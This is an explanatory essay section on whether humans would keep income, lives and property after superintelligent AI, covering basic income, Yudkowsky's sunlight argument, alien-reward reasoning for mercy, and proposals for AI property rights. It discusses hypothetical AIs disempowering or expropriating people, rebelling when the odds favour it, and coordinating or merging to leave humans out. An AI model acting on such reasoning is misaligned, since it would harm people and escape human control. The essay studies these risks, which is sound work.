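According to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the usual answer to the loss of paid work is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A government could easily afford this if machines made the country rich enough, but a ruler who needs nothing from people could also stop paying. Norway is an encouraging example because it was already a stable democracy when it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969. Its voters still decide what happens to the money, so sharing it doesn't depend on the government's foresight or kindness. People would be in a similar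 position if they secured control over the income from AI before their work lost its value.

### Sparing people because it costs so little

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to leave people alone just because their share of the available resources is tiny. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for light to reach Earth would mean giving up less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to pay unless he wants to. Keeping people alive could take even less energy, since 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

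If an AI would give up this little by sparing people, it would need to care about them only slightly to do so. That is a real reason for hope, but it depends on the AI's final goals. If sparing people also had some benefit to the AI, even a very small one would be enough.

Sparing people may require an AI to give up more than sunlight, though. An AI still confined to Earth can't treat the planet as a negligible part of its resources. Free people could also build another superintelligence to compete with it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI would rather not share the universe with any rival, because sharing would leave less for its own goals. The AI could reduce this danger without killing anyone by becoming too strong for a newcomer to threaten, or by controlling what people were able to build. Under the second option, people might live comfortably but would have no say in how they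 were governed.

A stronger party might also appear later, such as an alien civilization that judges an AI by how it treated the weak. This is one of the few reasons for mercy that grows stronger with a longer horizon, because such a civilization has more time to appear. Suppose it would take everything from an AI that had destroyed weaker beings and nothing from one that had spared them. An AI that valued every unit of its resources equally would then benefit from giving up Earth's sunlight, even if the chance of meeting this civilization were only one in a billion.

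But such small probabilities can also support the opposite conclusion. Another civilization might punish the AI for leaving potential rivals alive, or care about something unrelated to people. The argument works only if the AI has reason to think that a civilization that rewards mercy is more likely. Even then, the AI might try to satisfy that civilization by preserving only a few thousand people and a good archive.

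### Law as protection for the weak

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care less about whether robots share their values than about whether robots obey the law. He compared this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees may have few skills to sell, but they can live well where the law protects their savings. He thought that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people, people's savings could buy them a comfortable life in a much richer world.

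Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* explains why powerful AIs might respect laws that protect people's property. If AIs start taking property from people, each AI has to worry that it will be next. Giving AIs property of their own would also give them more to lose from a rebellion.

This fear could deter AIs from taking people's wealth even if the risk of conflict were small. Suppose AIs own 99% of all wealth and people own 1%. If taking people's share carried a 2% chance of a conflict that destroyed half of what the AIs owned, the AIs would on average lose about as much as they gained. If people owned only 0.01%, the AIs would have less to gain, so a chance of about 0.02% would be enough to deter them.

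Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a different case for legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that current law leaves people and AIs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting means trying to disempower the other side. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades, and the expected gains from future trade would give each a reason to keep the peace. In Shulman's terms, this raises the value of cooperating, so an AI would need better odds of success to gain by rebelling.

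The proposal works best while people still have something to sell. In *AI rights for human safety*, a forum discussion of the article, a reader asks whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply is that this depends partly on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. Another commenter compares people to South Korea, which has grown much richer even though the United States is richer still. Another participant doubts that people will keep even a comparative advantage for long.

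In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi says the main difference between the two proposals is whether they depend on human labor. Salib and Goldstein imagine that AIs will still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centers. Assadi's argument about fear of expropriation doesn't require this, but it does require several AIs that rely on the same laws.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares question whether AIs would need the rule of law in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They think a single AI might gain control of the whole world and then have no other owners to reassure. Several AIs could coordinate with one another and leave people out. They might also build a common successor to pursue all their goals, or merge their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a coalition that had already divided up the available resources would not want to share them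 with newcomers.

Human history supports the worry that owners can protect one another while robbing everyone else. In the 1830s, the United States government forced the Cherokee and other Native nations off their land in the Southeast. The settlers who took over the land did not conclude that the government would seize their farms next, because the law clearly distinguished them from the people who had been expelled. AIs could distinguish themselves from humans just as clearly. Hanson's retirees also have an advantage over humans living among AIs, because most workers expect to retire one day, whereas no AI expects to become human.

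The law is most likely to protect people if many AIs share power, use the same courts and contracts as people, and cannot easily replace that legal system. Even then, property rights protect only what people already own. According to the World Inequality Report 2022, the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. If their work lost its value, most of them would depend on others to share with them.
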